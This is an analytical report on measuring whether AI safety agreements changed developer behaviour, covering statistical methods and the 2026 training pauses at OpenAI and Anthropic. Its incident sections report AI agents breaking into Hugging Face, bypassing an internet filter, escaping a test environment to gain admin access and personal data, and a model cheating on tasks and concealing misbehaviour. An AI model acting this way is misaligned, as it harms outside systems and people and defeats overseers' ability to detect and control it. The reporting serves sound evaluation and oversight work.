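If every important developer signs an agreement, the companies left outside it may be too small or too different to show what the signatories would have done without it. An evaluator can still use other differences. Chance may have made some companies more likely to sign, a legal cutoff may cover one model but not another, and some companies may have had to change more than others to comply. An agreement also usually covers only part of what a company does, which gives the evaluator another difference to use.

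### Finding something that affects who signs

An instrument is something that makes a party more likely to sign but has no other link to the outcome. Suppose a government draws lots to invite 50 of 100 AI companies to a summit. Of the invited companies, 80% sign an agreement there, and 30% of the others sign it later. Over the next two years, the share of models sent to outside testers rises by an average of 26.5 points among invited companies and 24 points among the rest. The lottery made the two groups alike, so the difference of 2.5 points should come from the invitations. If they mattered only because they led more companies to sign, then

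effect of signing = 2.5 / (0.8 − 0.3) = 5 points.

Strictly, this is the average effect on companies that signed because they were invited. The effect could differ for companies that would have signed anyway.

The estimate will be wrong if the instrument affects the outcome other than through signing. Suppose the summit included a security briefing that raised testing by 1 point at every invited company, whether or not it signed. The difference between the groups would then be 3.5 points, and the estimate would rise to 7. The error is much larger if the instrument is weak. If invitations had raised the share that signed by only 10 points, the difference would be 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points, and the estimate would be 1.5/0.1 = 15 points, three times the true effect.

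This seems to happen often. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (Lal, Lockhart and colleagues, 2023) replicated 67 articles containing 70 such designs. Researchers usually turn to an instrument because they think an ordinary regression exaggerates the effect, but the instrument gave a larger estimate in 68 of the 70 designs. In 24, the estimate was at least five times as large. Lal and colleagues mainly blame instruments that were weak, affected the outcome directly or shared causes with it.

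### The International Criminal Court as an instrument for Kyoto

Countries that expected their emissions to fall had the most reason to accept a target under the Kyoto Protocol. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes, as an instrument. Their earlier paper, *What a Difference Kyoto Made* (2011), explains that joining either one raised worries about national sovereignty, so a government willing to join one was more likely to join the other. Joining the court also has no obvious effect on how much coal a country burns.

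The draft version, *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2011), compares average emissions in 1997–2000 with those in 2004–2007 for 40 countries that together produce over 80% of the world's carbon dioxide. Members of the court were about 44 percentage points more likely to take on a Kyoto target. The study also uses two other instruments, the court membership of large nearby countries and each country's past population growth.

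Aichele and Felbermayr measured both what each country emitted and its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions caused by what its people and businesses buy:

footprint = domestic emissions + emissions from making imports − emissions from making exports.

| Countries with Kyoto targets compared with the others | Domestic emissions | Carbon footprint | Net carbon imports, relative to domestic emissions |
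|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | −16% | −8% | +9 points |
| Adjusted for population and income | −8% | no change | +8 points |
| With instruments and further adjustments | −7% | +6%, not significant | +14 points |

On these estimates, the treaty reduced emissions inside the committed countries, but those countries offset the reduction by importing more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere. Economists call this carbon leakage. A later paper, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, found that the treaty increased committed countries' imports of carbon from countries without commitments by about 8%. An AI agreement could have a similar result if it limited the models that signatories train but not the ones they buy. A signatory could then pay an outside contractor to train a model, and a count of the signatories' own training runs would not include it.

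The instruments are not entirely convincing. Statisticians measure an instrument's strength with a number called F, which by a common rule of thumb should be above 10. F was about 36 with all three instruments but 4.3 with only the two based on the court, so the study relies heavily on population growth. But populations were growing fastest in poorer countries that were still industrialising, where emissions per person might have risen faster than in rich countries even without Kyoto.

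The court has a similar problem, since China and India both stayed out of it and were industrialising quickly. The study includes a separate adjustment for China. When China is dropped, the estimated cut in emissions falls to about 5% and is no longer significant at the usual level. A government's attitude could also affect both its ratification of treaties and its country's emissions. The method looks only at changes over time, which removes the effect of any lasting enthusiasm for international cooperation. But if a new government came to power around 2002, ratified both treaties and cut emissions for its own reasons, the study would count that cut as an effect of Kyoto.

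When a study uses several instruments, researchers can test whether they give similar estimates, and in the main results they did. This is only mildly reassuring, because instruments with the same flaw will also give similar estimates. Using the instruments barely changed the estimated cut, from 8% to 7%. Either selection mattered little once the study had adjusted for income and population, or the instruments had the same bias as the simpler comparison. A follow-up, *The Effect of the Kyoto Protocol on Carbon Emissions* (2013), estimated a cut of about 10% but described it as "only moderately statistically significant".

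The leakage result also has a rival explanation, China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Most of the countries ratified Kyoto in 2002, China's first year as a member. Dropping China from the sample hardly changes the increase in net carbon imports, but other countries' imports from China still count towards that increase. If European countries increased their trade with China more than others did, some of the apparent leakage would have happened without the treaty.

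### Does any AI agreement have a plausible instrument?

An instrument for signing requires that some developers haven't signed, though they needn't resemble the signatories. If every developer signs, signing no longer varies, so the instrument would have to predict something that does, such as how early each company signed or how strict its auditor is.

For the 2023 commitments, the closest equivalent to the court might be a company's record of joining voluntary pledges on unrelated subjects, such as climate change. That record would probably predict who signed, but a company that joins many pledges may care more about its reputation, and so test its models more even without signing. For the White House Accord, good relations with the Trump administration might predict which companies signed, but they could also help a company win government contracts or export licences, which affect how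 fast it can develop new models.

The best instruments are close to random. If a government assigned strict and lenient auditors by lottery, an evaluator could compare the companies that got each kind. But the Accord's signatories hire their own auditors, so a careful company may choose a strict one. No AI agreement so far seems to have a usable instrument.

### Comparing models just above and below a legal line

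The EU's AI Act requires developers of all general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, document their models and have a copyright policy. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of widespread harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. Developers of models above this threshold must also assess and reduce risks, try to make the models misbehave, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

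The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the law. Its safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, so few important developers are left for comparison. But an evaluator could use a regression discontinuity design, comparing models trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP with those trained with slightly less. These models should be similar in most other ways, so a sudden jump in testing at that threshold would probably come from the rules. The design would measure the combined effect of the law and the code, since the safety duties in both begin at 10²⁵ FLOP.

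The design assumes that developers don't choose which side of the line to be on, but a developer can stop training a little early to avoid the extra duties. Suppose developers plan 10 models just below the line and 10 just above it. In each group, 5 developers use outside testers and 5 don't, and the law doesn't change this. But of the 5 developers above the line who don't use outside testers, 4 stop training early, so their models end up below it.

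| | Models | With outside tests | Share tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the line | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Just below the line | 14 | 5 | 36% |

The law appears to have raised testing by about 48 points, but its only effect was to make four models slightly smaller. An evaluator would suspect a problem from the uneven numbers, 14 models against 6. But this check works only if developers report their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to verify those reports. It adds that developers might get around a threshold through distillation or by splitting a training run so that no single report covers all of it.

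The line is also less sharp than it looks, because the Commission can decide that a model below it poses systemic risk. A company with models on both sides may also test them all in the same way, and then testing would not jump at the line even if the rules had greatly increased it.

Growth in compute causes another problem. Suppose a developer trains its best model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold, and quadruples its training compute each year. The next year's model uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold, and the one after that uses eight times the threshold. Within two years, the developer has no leading model near the threshold. According to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, Austria's regulator estimated that Meta's Llama 3 405B had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

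*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Many models will still be trained with compute near the threshold, but more and more of them will be small or come from companies that are behind. Comparing these models with the leading ones would bring back the selection problem, and we would learn little about the leading developers by comparing these models with each other.

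A higher threshold would make the leading models comparable again for a while. France and Germany wanted to raise it, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

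If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, models between the old and new thresholds would no longer fall under the presumption, and an evaluator could check whether their developers tested them less. A drop in testing would suggest that the rules had probably been keeping it up. The rules might still have mattered if testing didn't drop, because a company that has built a testing team to comply may keep it.

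### Comparing companies that had further to go

Even when every company signs an agreement, it requires some to change more than others. Suppose all the signatories promise to send at least 60% of their models to outside testers. Half of them already do, and the other half send only 20%.

| | Before | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that already met the terms | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
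| Companies that had to change | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect on companies that had to change is 35 − 25 = 10 points. If the agreement had no effect on the other half and each company released the same number of models, the average effect across all signatories was 5 points.

This assumes that both groups would otherwise have gained 25 points. But companies that are behind often catch up anyway. If the lagging group would have gained 4 points on the leaders without the agreement, the agreement's effect on that group was only 6 points, and the average effect was 3. An evaluator can check whether the group was already catching up in the years before the agreement.

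The comparison also misses any effect on companies that already met the terms. The table would look the same if the agreement had encouraged those companies to relax and both groups would have gained 30 points without it. In that case, the agreement would have lowered testing by 5 points in the companies that already met the terms and raised it by 5 in the others, so its average effect would be zero.

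Kyoto does badly on this kind of test. If the treaty reduced emissions, the cuts should be largest in countries with demanding targets. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, however, the estimated cut of about 7% disappears when the study leaves out the eight formerly communist countries. Those countries were already emitting far less than their targets allowed, so, as Almer and Winkler point out, they had little economic reason to cut further. This makes the estimate harder to believe. But leaving out eight of 40 countries also makes the results less precise, and a version that left out only Germany, Poland, Romania and Slovakia still found a cut of about 7%.

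xAI may have had the most to change under the White House Accord, since it was the only signatory that hadn't made the 2023 commitments. A large change at xAI after September 2026 would be consistent with the Accord having an effect. But xAI is only one company, and young companies often add controls as they grow.

### Comparing practices inside the same company

An evaluator can also compare something an agreement covers with something similar that it doesn't. Suppose an agreement requires outside tests of whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks but doesn't mention tests for political bias. The evaluator could compare the cyberattack tests with political bias tests, or with the checks outsiders sometimes make for security flaws in the signatories' ordinary software.

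| Share with outside tests | Before | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, for hacking ability (covered) | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| AI models, for political bias (not covered) | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Ordinary software, for security flaws (not covered) | 50% | 52% | 2 points |

If both kinds of test on AI models would have grown equally without the agreement, its effect on tests for hacking ability was 30 − 25 = 5 points. This estimate would be too low if the agreement also increased tests for bias, which is quite possible because a tester who already has access to a model can easily run one more test. It would be too high if companies cut back on tests for bias to run the extra hacking tests.

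Testing of ordinary software is a negative control, an outcome that other influences could have affected but the agreement could not. If these tests had also risen by 30 points, a general drive for better security would be the likely cause of the whole increase. They rose by only 2 points, so such a drive is an unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be something specific to AI, such as customers who insist on outside tests only for AI models. The agreement's effect on hacking tests is about 5 points if those customers caused the rise in tests for bias, but could be as high as 28 if the agreement caused that rise.

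Another negative control could help narrow this range. Customers who worry about AI probably also want outside checks on how an AI company handles their data. If the agreement doesn't cover data handling and those checks also rose by about 25 points, customer demand is the more likely explanation. A negative control has to respond to the rival cause but not to the agreement, and it may take several to cover all the plausible rival causes.

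Negative controls can also reveal a bad instrument. Kyoto could not have affected emissions in the early 1990s, before governments had negotiated it. If emissions were already growing more slowly then in countries that later joined the International Criminal Court, court membership is related to emissions for some other reason. Lal and colleagues recommend placebo tests of this kind. Court membership might well fail one, because Almer and Winkler found that emissions in countries with and without Kyoto targets had already been following different trends before 1997.

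An evaluator could use the EU's code to compare practices within a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work and who checks that it is effective. They must describe these roles in their safety frameworks, so an evaluator has a record to start from. With access to internal documents, the evaluator could find out when each company created these roles and when it created similar roles for risks outside the code, such as workplace safety. If a company created both sets in the same month, it was probably reorganising all its risk management, and the code may have had little to do with the change.

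The same approach could work for the Accord's board committees. Nvidia's new panel on export controls, which the Accord doesn't call for, shows that boards also set up committees for other reasons. If signatories create committees on other subjects about as often as on AI safety, the Accord deserves little credit for the safety committees. But with six companies and perhaps one or two new committees each, the counts could easily match or differ by chance.

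## What caused the AI development pauses of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their most advanced work in 2026, and both signed the White House Accord that September. Pauses at two companies provide far too few cases for matching, synthetic controls or any other statistical comparison. An evaluator can instead use process tracing, which means testing rival explanations of one event against documents, dates and testimony about how it happened.

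### How evidence counts for or against an explanation

Suppose a company postpones training a model, and we want to know whether a security incident there was the reason. If it was, the incident must have come before the decision. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called a requirement like this a hoop test. Failing the test rules out the explanation, but passing doesn't confirm it, because companies often have incidents without postponing anything.

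A memo in which the head of the company orders the delay because of the incident would be what Van Evera called a smoking gun. Hardly anyone would write such a memo if the incident had nothing to do with the delay, so finding it would nearly prove that the incident caused the delay. Failing to find it would be much weaker evidence against that, because the decision may have been made in a conversation, or the company may not show its memos to outsiders.

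Most evidence is weaker than a smoking gun, and Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh it. If H is the explanation and E is the evidence, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

Suppose we start by giving the incident explanation a 20% chance, and the company then denies that an incident was the reason. If an incident was the reason, the company might admit it or say nothing, so we put the chance of a denial at 0.3. If an incident was not the reason, we put it at 0.6, since even an innocent company might not think to mention the subject. The explanation's chance falls to

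(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.54 = 11%.

If we thought the company was equally likely to issue the denial whether or not there had been an incident, the chance would stay at 20%. If we thought it would deny a real incident only one time in twenty, the chance would fall to 2%. The table compares the denial with the other two kinds of evidence, again starting from 20%.

| Evidence | Chance of it if an incident was the reason | Chance of it otherwise | New estimate if we find it | New estimate if we don't |
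|---|---|---|---|---|
| An incident came before the decision | 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 0% |
| A memo orders the delay because of an incident | 0.2 | 0.005 | 91% | 17% |
| The company denies that an incident was the reason | 0.3 | 0.6 | 11% | 30% |

These chances are invented, and in a real case people would disagree about them. The "otherwise" column is especially hard to fill in because it averages over every other explanation. For example, a company that delayed to impress investors may be more eager to deny an incident than one that was waiting for chips.

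The rule can be applied to each piece of evidence in turn. If an incident came first, the estimate rises from 20% to 33%, and a denial then brings it back to 20%. But this works only if each piece adds something new. A prospectus and an essay from the same company are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### The order of events

Most of these dates come from the companies' own announcements.

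| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that its coming model, Astra, may have critical hacking abilities, and pauses Astra work that lacks stricter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it has halted some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments |
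| 12 September | Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for slower AI development |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses further work on its most capable models |
| 29 September | Both companies sign the White House Accord |
| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors that it has delayed training its next frontier model |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the same delay publicly, from November to January |

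Only the last of these pauses could be a response to the signed Accord.

### Why did OpenAI pause training in August?

OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). One was the Hugging Face incident. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

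The two causes seem to have produced different parts of the pause. After the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from doing work that could run code or reach the internet, and later let some of that work resume case by case. It applied its strictest controls to Astra and other hacking-related work because of what Astra might be able to do.

The dates suggest that the incident came first as a cause too. *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”* (2026), by the Chinese news agency 财联社, points out that the two weeks must have begun at least two weeks before the announcement. They therefore began by 4 August, at least three days before OpenAI said publicly that Astra might be critical. OpenAI may have seen worrying test results before it published them, so the dates don't rule out the framework as a cause.

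A chip shortage is a less convincing explanation. Help Net Security reports that the new monitoring increases the computing power needed for the work it covers by about 20%, which would be an odd addition for a company running out of computing power. But holding back the largest run would free many chips for other uses, and OpenAI hasn't published how it used them.

OpenAI also had a reason to advertise its caution. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), the Financial Times had reported that the company had dissolved its team for assessing severe risks, which OpenAI denied. The wish to look careful could explain the announcement on 18 August, but it is a weaker explanation for the pause itself, which had probably begun two weeks earlier.

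The expected-regulation explanation easily passes a hoop test, because in June President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for federal review of new models. But the scheme concerned every frontier developer, and the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described Meta as speeding up at the same time. Unlike OpenAI, Meta hadn't just had its agents break into another company, so the contrast fits the incident explanation better, though one headline is weak evidence.

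The commitments OpenAI made to the White House in July 2023 may have contributed to the August pause. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework a few months later, in late 2023. If it did so because of the commitments, they contributed to whatever part of the pause came from the framework. But OpenAI might have written a framework anyway. The Seoul commitments, which required such frameworks, can't explain the first version because they were made later, in May 2024.

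### Why did OpenAI pause again in September?

Press accounts disagree about what caused the September pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that got past an internet filter during a training run on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) connects it with incidents during the summer. Both accounts point to some incident, so the disagreement matters little for judging the Accord's effect.

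It is harder to tell why the pause was so broad. OpenAI stopped the run in which the agent had escaped, then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. If all that work relied on similar filters, a careful engineer would have stopped it whether or not anyone was negotiating an agreement. If it didn't, OpenAI paused more than the incident required, and the accord it was about to sign at the White House could have given it other reasons to do so. The filter settings for the other runs would help more than the date in deciding between these explanations.

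### Why did Anthropic halt evaluations?

The incident explanation is strongest for the evaluations that Anthropic halted in August. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company told investors an error had left a test environment connected to the internet, and that four models had reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, used it to become an administrator of another organisation's system and accessed someone's personal data.

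Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations before release and paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). These measures closely matched the fault, since the models had escaped during cybersecurity evaluations. A company that only wanted to impress regulators or investors could have chosen something more visible. Anthropic reported the measures four weeks before anyone signed the Accord.

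### Why did Anthropic delay its next model?

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is the hardest to explain. It concerns pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models, and it needed at least six more weeks to meet that requirement. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had led to the delay.

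This denial counts against a breach at Anthropic as the direct reason for the delay, but much less against an indirect effect of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had named that incident as one of two things that convinced him AI development should slow down, the other being AI's growing ability to speed up AI research. He also urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. The incident may therefore have led Anthropic to raise its standards, and the higher standards may have led to the delay.

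Anthropic was not short of cash, but a shortage of chips is harder to rule out. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, but that total doesn't show whether the machines for this run would have been ready in November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested another explanation, that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. A schedule from before the decision could test both explanations. If Anthropic had reserved a working cluster for the run in November and then had to find other work for it, the delay was probably deliberate.

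Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had also moved several dozen technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from teams that build more capable models, and that more than 100 further moves were under way. A chip shortage alone wouldn't explain transfers on that scale very well, though it would make them easier, because people waiting for a training run have less to do.

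**Commercial advantage.** A week after Amodei called for a slowdown, three sources said that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its own share sale to counter OpenAI's momentum (The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay therefore didn't hold back any of the products Anthropic was selling that autumn.

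A reputation for caution may also help Anthropic commercially. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many employees had joined because of the company's responsible practices, and that rivals often copied those practices to compete for staff. The stated reason may still be true, since a company can delay for safety and also expect to gain from it.

The share price is poor evidence about the motive. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but as Tech Trenches points out, the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy.

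How much Anthropic gave up by delaying is also disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Both could be roughly right, since a later release can reduce sales without slowing research much. But the less Anthropic gave up, the more easily a modest gain in reputation could explain the delay.

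**Expected regulation.** Amodei described Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following the legislation he was proposing. The delay might then be an attempt to bring rules about rather than to prepare for rules that were already coming. If companies slowed down shortly before a new law, an evaluator shouldn't assume that the law caused the slowdown, because some may have slowed down to make the law more likely.

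The Accord does not require companies to postpone training, and its four layers of control do not include protecting model weights from theft, which was Anthropic's main stated reason for postponing. It does call for controls on a model's alignment during training, so a company that found its controls inadequate might decide to wait. Amodei mentions the Accord in connection with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get almost the same access as employees. On 12 September he had already committed Anthropic to using them, and he suggested that the Accord advocated similar steps for the rest of the industry. On that point, the influence may have run mostly from Anthropic to the Accord.

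Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know when it decided on the delay. It told investors on 26 October that it had decided "recently", which could mean before or after the Accord. The company's earlier drafts might narrow this down. It submitted the first one confidentially on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), and American rules require companies to publish such drafts before they begin marketing their shares. If a draft from before 29 September mentions the delay, the signed Accord can't have caused it.

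Based on current evidence, the Accord was probably not necessary for the delay. Concerns about theft and about faster AI research, which the Hugging Face incident heightened, would explain the delay even without an agreement.

### How far can we trust what companies say about themselves?

Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's public essay describe the same delay with different emphasis. The prospectus lists stronger protection against theft and a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to the business, while the essay describes a higher standard of safety, including alignment. Tech Trenches reasonably argues that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence than the essay that a delay happened, but it is not much better evidence of the reason, because companies list almost every imaginable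 risk to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Neither document can establish how long the delay was. No outsider saw the original November date, and outsiders may not see the run begin. Embedded evaluators, who Amodei says have begun working with Anthropic, could help. With an employee's access, they could check the old schedule and see whether pretraining starts in January. They would be most useful if they could publish their findings without the company's approval.

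A statement that embarrasses the speaker usually deserves more weight than a flattering one. OpenAI's admission that its own agents' attack had contributed to the August pause was embarrassing, though the attack was already public, so admitting it did the company little further harm. Anthropic's claim that it acted before anything went wrong is flattering, and a company would be fairly likely to make such a claim whether or not it was true.

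### Could the Accord have caused pauses before anyone signed it?

The Accord could have caused OpenAI's August pause through anticipation only if someone who influenced the decision knew by about 4 August that an agreement was likely. An evaluator could apply this hoop test by finding out when the White House first approached the companies and when it sent them a draft. If the first approach came in September, the Accord played no part in the August pauses at either company.

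An early approach to OpenAI about the agreement wouldn't be enough to show that the agreement caused the pause, since the incident would explain the pause just as well. Better evidence would be an internal message recommending a pause so that OpenAI would meet the coming terms, or new controls that copied unusual wording from a draft. It would also help if companies that had seen the draft slowed down while similar companies that hadn't seen it carried on. But with so few companies to compare, the internal messages would be more useful.

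The public record contains nothing like this. ETV Bharat reported that when Sam Altman announced the August pause, he said the whole industry should coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI had acted independently. He had some interest in claiming the decision as his own, so this is only mild evidence against anticipation. The September pause came much closer to the signing, and by then OpenAI very likely knew about the Accord. But anticipation would have to explain something that the incidents don't, such as why OpenAI paused as much work as it did.

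### What if two causes would each have been enough?

The leading American developers face many demands, including those of the EU's AI Act, the Accord and their own safety policies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Several of these demands can lead a company to take the same action.

Suppose that the Accord and an EU rule would each have been enough to make a company hire an outside auditor. The usual test of a cause is whether the result would have happened without it. By this test, neither caused the hiring, because the other would have been enough on its own. Yet the company would not have hired an auditor if both had been absent.

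The test gives correct answers to two separate questions, but the answers don't add up to the joint effect. In 1953, the economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the players in a game. To apply it to causes, we imagine adding them one at a time in every possible order. Each cause's share is the average of what it adds across those orders.

| Order | Added by the Accord | Added by the EU rule |
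|---|---|---|
| Accord, then EU rule | 1 audit | 0 |
| EU rule, then Accord | 0 | 1 audit |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shares always add up to the whole effect, but they can be unequal. Suppose the company's own policy would have been enough alone, while the Accord and a state law would have been enough only together. The audit would still happen if any one of the three were removed, so again none of them gets credit under the usual test. Of the six possible orders, the policy makes the difference in four, and the Accord and the state law in one each, so their shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

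If the incident and the framework would each have been enough to cause the whole of OpenAI's August pause, the method would give each half the credit. The Accord would get none unless the company had anticipated it, because adding it would make no difference, whatever order the causes were added in. The method therefore distinguishes a redundant cause from one that played no part.

But Shapley's equal split gives both orders the same weight, even when the documents show which cause acted first. If OpenAI had already paused because of the incident when it learned about Astra's abilities, most people would say that the incident caused the pause and that the framework would only have caused it a few days later.

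The shares also depend on how an evaluator counts the causes. If the EU's law and its voluntary code would each have led to the audit, counting them separately reduces the Accord's share from a half to a third, although nothing about the Accord has changed. The method also requires an estimate of what would have happened under every combination of causes. Six possible causes have 64 combinations, only one of which happened. Some may hardly make sense, such as the Accord without the incidents that helped bring it about.

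A government deciding whether to sign an agreement needs to know what the agreement would add to existing rules. If the EU rule is already in force and certain to stay, the Accord adds no audits, whatever share of the credit Shapley's method gives it. If the EU rule might lapse, the Accord has some value as a backup. Suppose each has a 20% chance of lapsing, independently of the other. The chance that the company still has an auditor is 80% with the EU rule alone and 96% with both. Signing the Accord therefore raises that chance by 16 percentage points at the time of the decision, even if the EU rule turns out to stay in force and an evaluator later finds that the Accord made no difference.

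## Did the outcome change, or only the way it is measured?

An agreement can change the record of an outcome without changing the outcome. Suppose that in the year before AI companies sign an agreement, they have 20 incidents, such as an AI agent entering a system without permission, and their monitoring detects 25% of them. The agreement requires the companies to report incidents and to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. The next year there are 12 incidents, and the companies and evaluators together detect 75% of them, so the number detected rises from 5 to 9 even though fewer incidents occurred.

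| | Incidents | Share detected | Incidents recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the agreement | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| Year after | 12 | 75% | 9 |

The record shows an increase of 80%, although the true number fell by 40%. The number recorded is the true number times the share detected, so

9/5 = (12/20) × (75/25) = 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

Comparing signatories with outsiders doesn't correct this. If companies outside the agreement recorded 5 incidents in both years, difference-in-differences would attribute 4 extra incidents to the agreement, because only the signatories' detection improved.

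The error can also make an agreement look better than it is. If companies pay a penalty for every incident they report, their staff may look less hard for incidents. If 20 incidents occurred in each of two years and the share detected fell from 25% to 15%, the number recorded would drop from 5 to 3.

Something similar happened with thyroid cancer in South Korea. After the government began a national screening programme for other cancers in 1999, many clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound scan as a cheap extra. Hyeong Sik Ahn, Hyun Jung Kim and Gilbert Welch reported in 2014 that doctors had diagnosed thyroid cancer 15 times as often in 2011 as in 1993, while the death rate had hardly changed. Most of the additional tumours were small and would probably never have caused harm. Deaths were the better measure because doctors notice them with or without screening.

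For AI, the closest equivalent is an incident that someone outside the company notices, such as a break-in that the victim reports. An agreement has little effect on how well victims protect themselves, so it shouldn't change how many of these incidents become known. Public databases of AI incidents are less reliable because they depend mostly on news reports, and journalists probably write more about AI after a summer of alarming events.

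A fall in visible misbehaviour is ambiguous too. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found this somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

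METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, depends on how METR scores cheating. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
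|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

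An agreement on alignment could appear to speed up or slow down AI progress, depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose a company signs one and trains its next model not to cheat, without making it any more capable. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, so the time horizon rises because the model now completes some of those tasks honestly. If cheating counts as success, the time horizon falls because the model now fails some tasks it would have passed by cheating.

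METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, and based this partly on OpenAI's other test results and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge whether a model is dangerous, but an evaluator can't use the conclusion to test whether an agreement changed the trend, because METR partly assumed that the trend had continued.

Even without cheating, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to a model's results:

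P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

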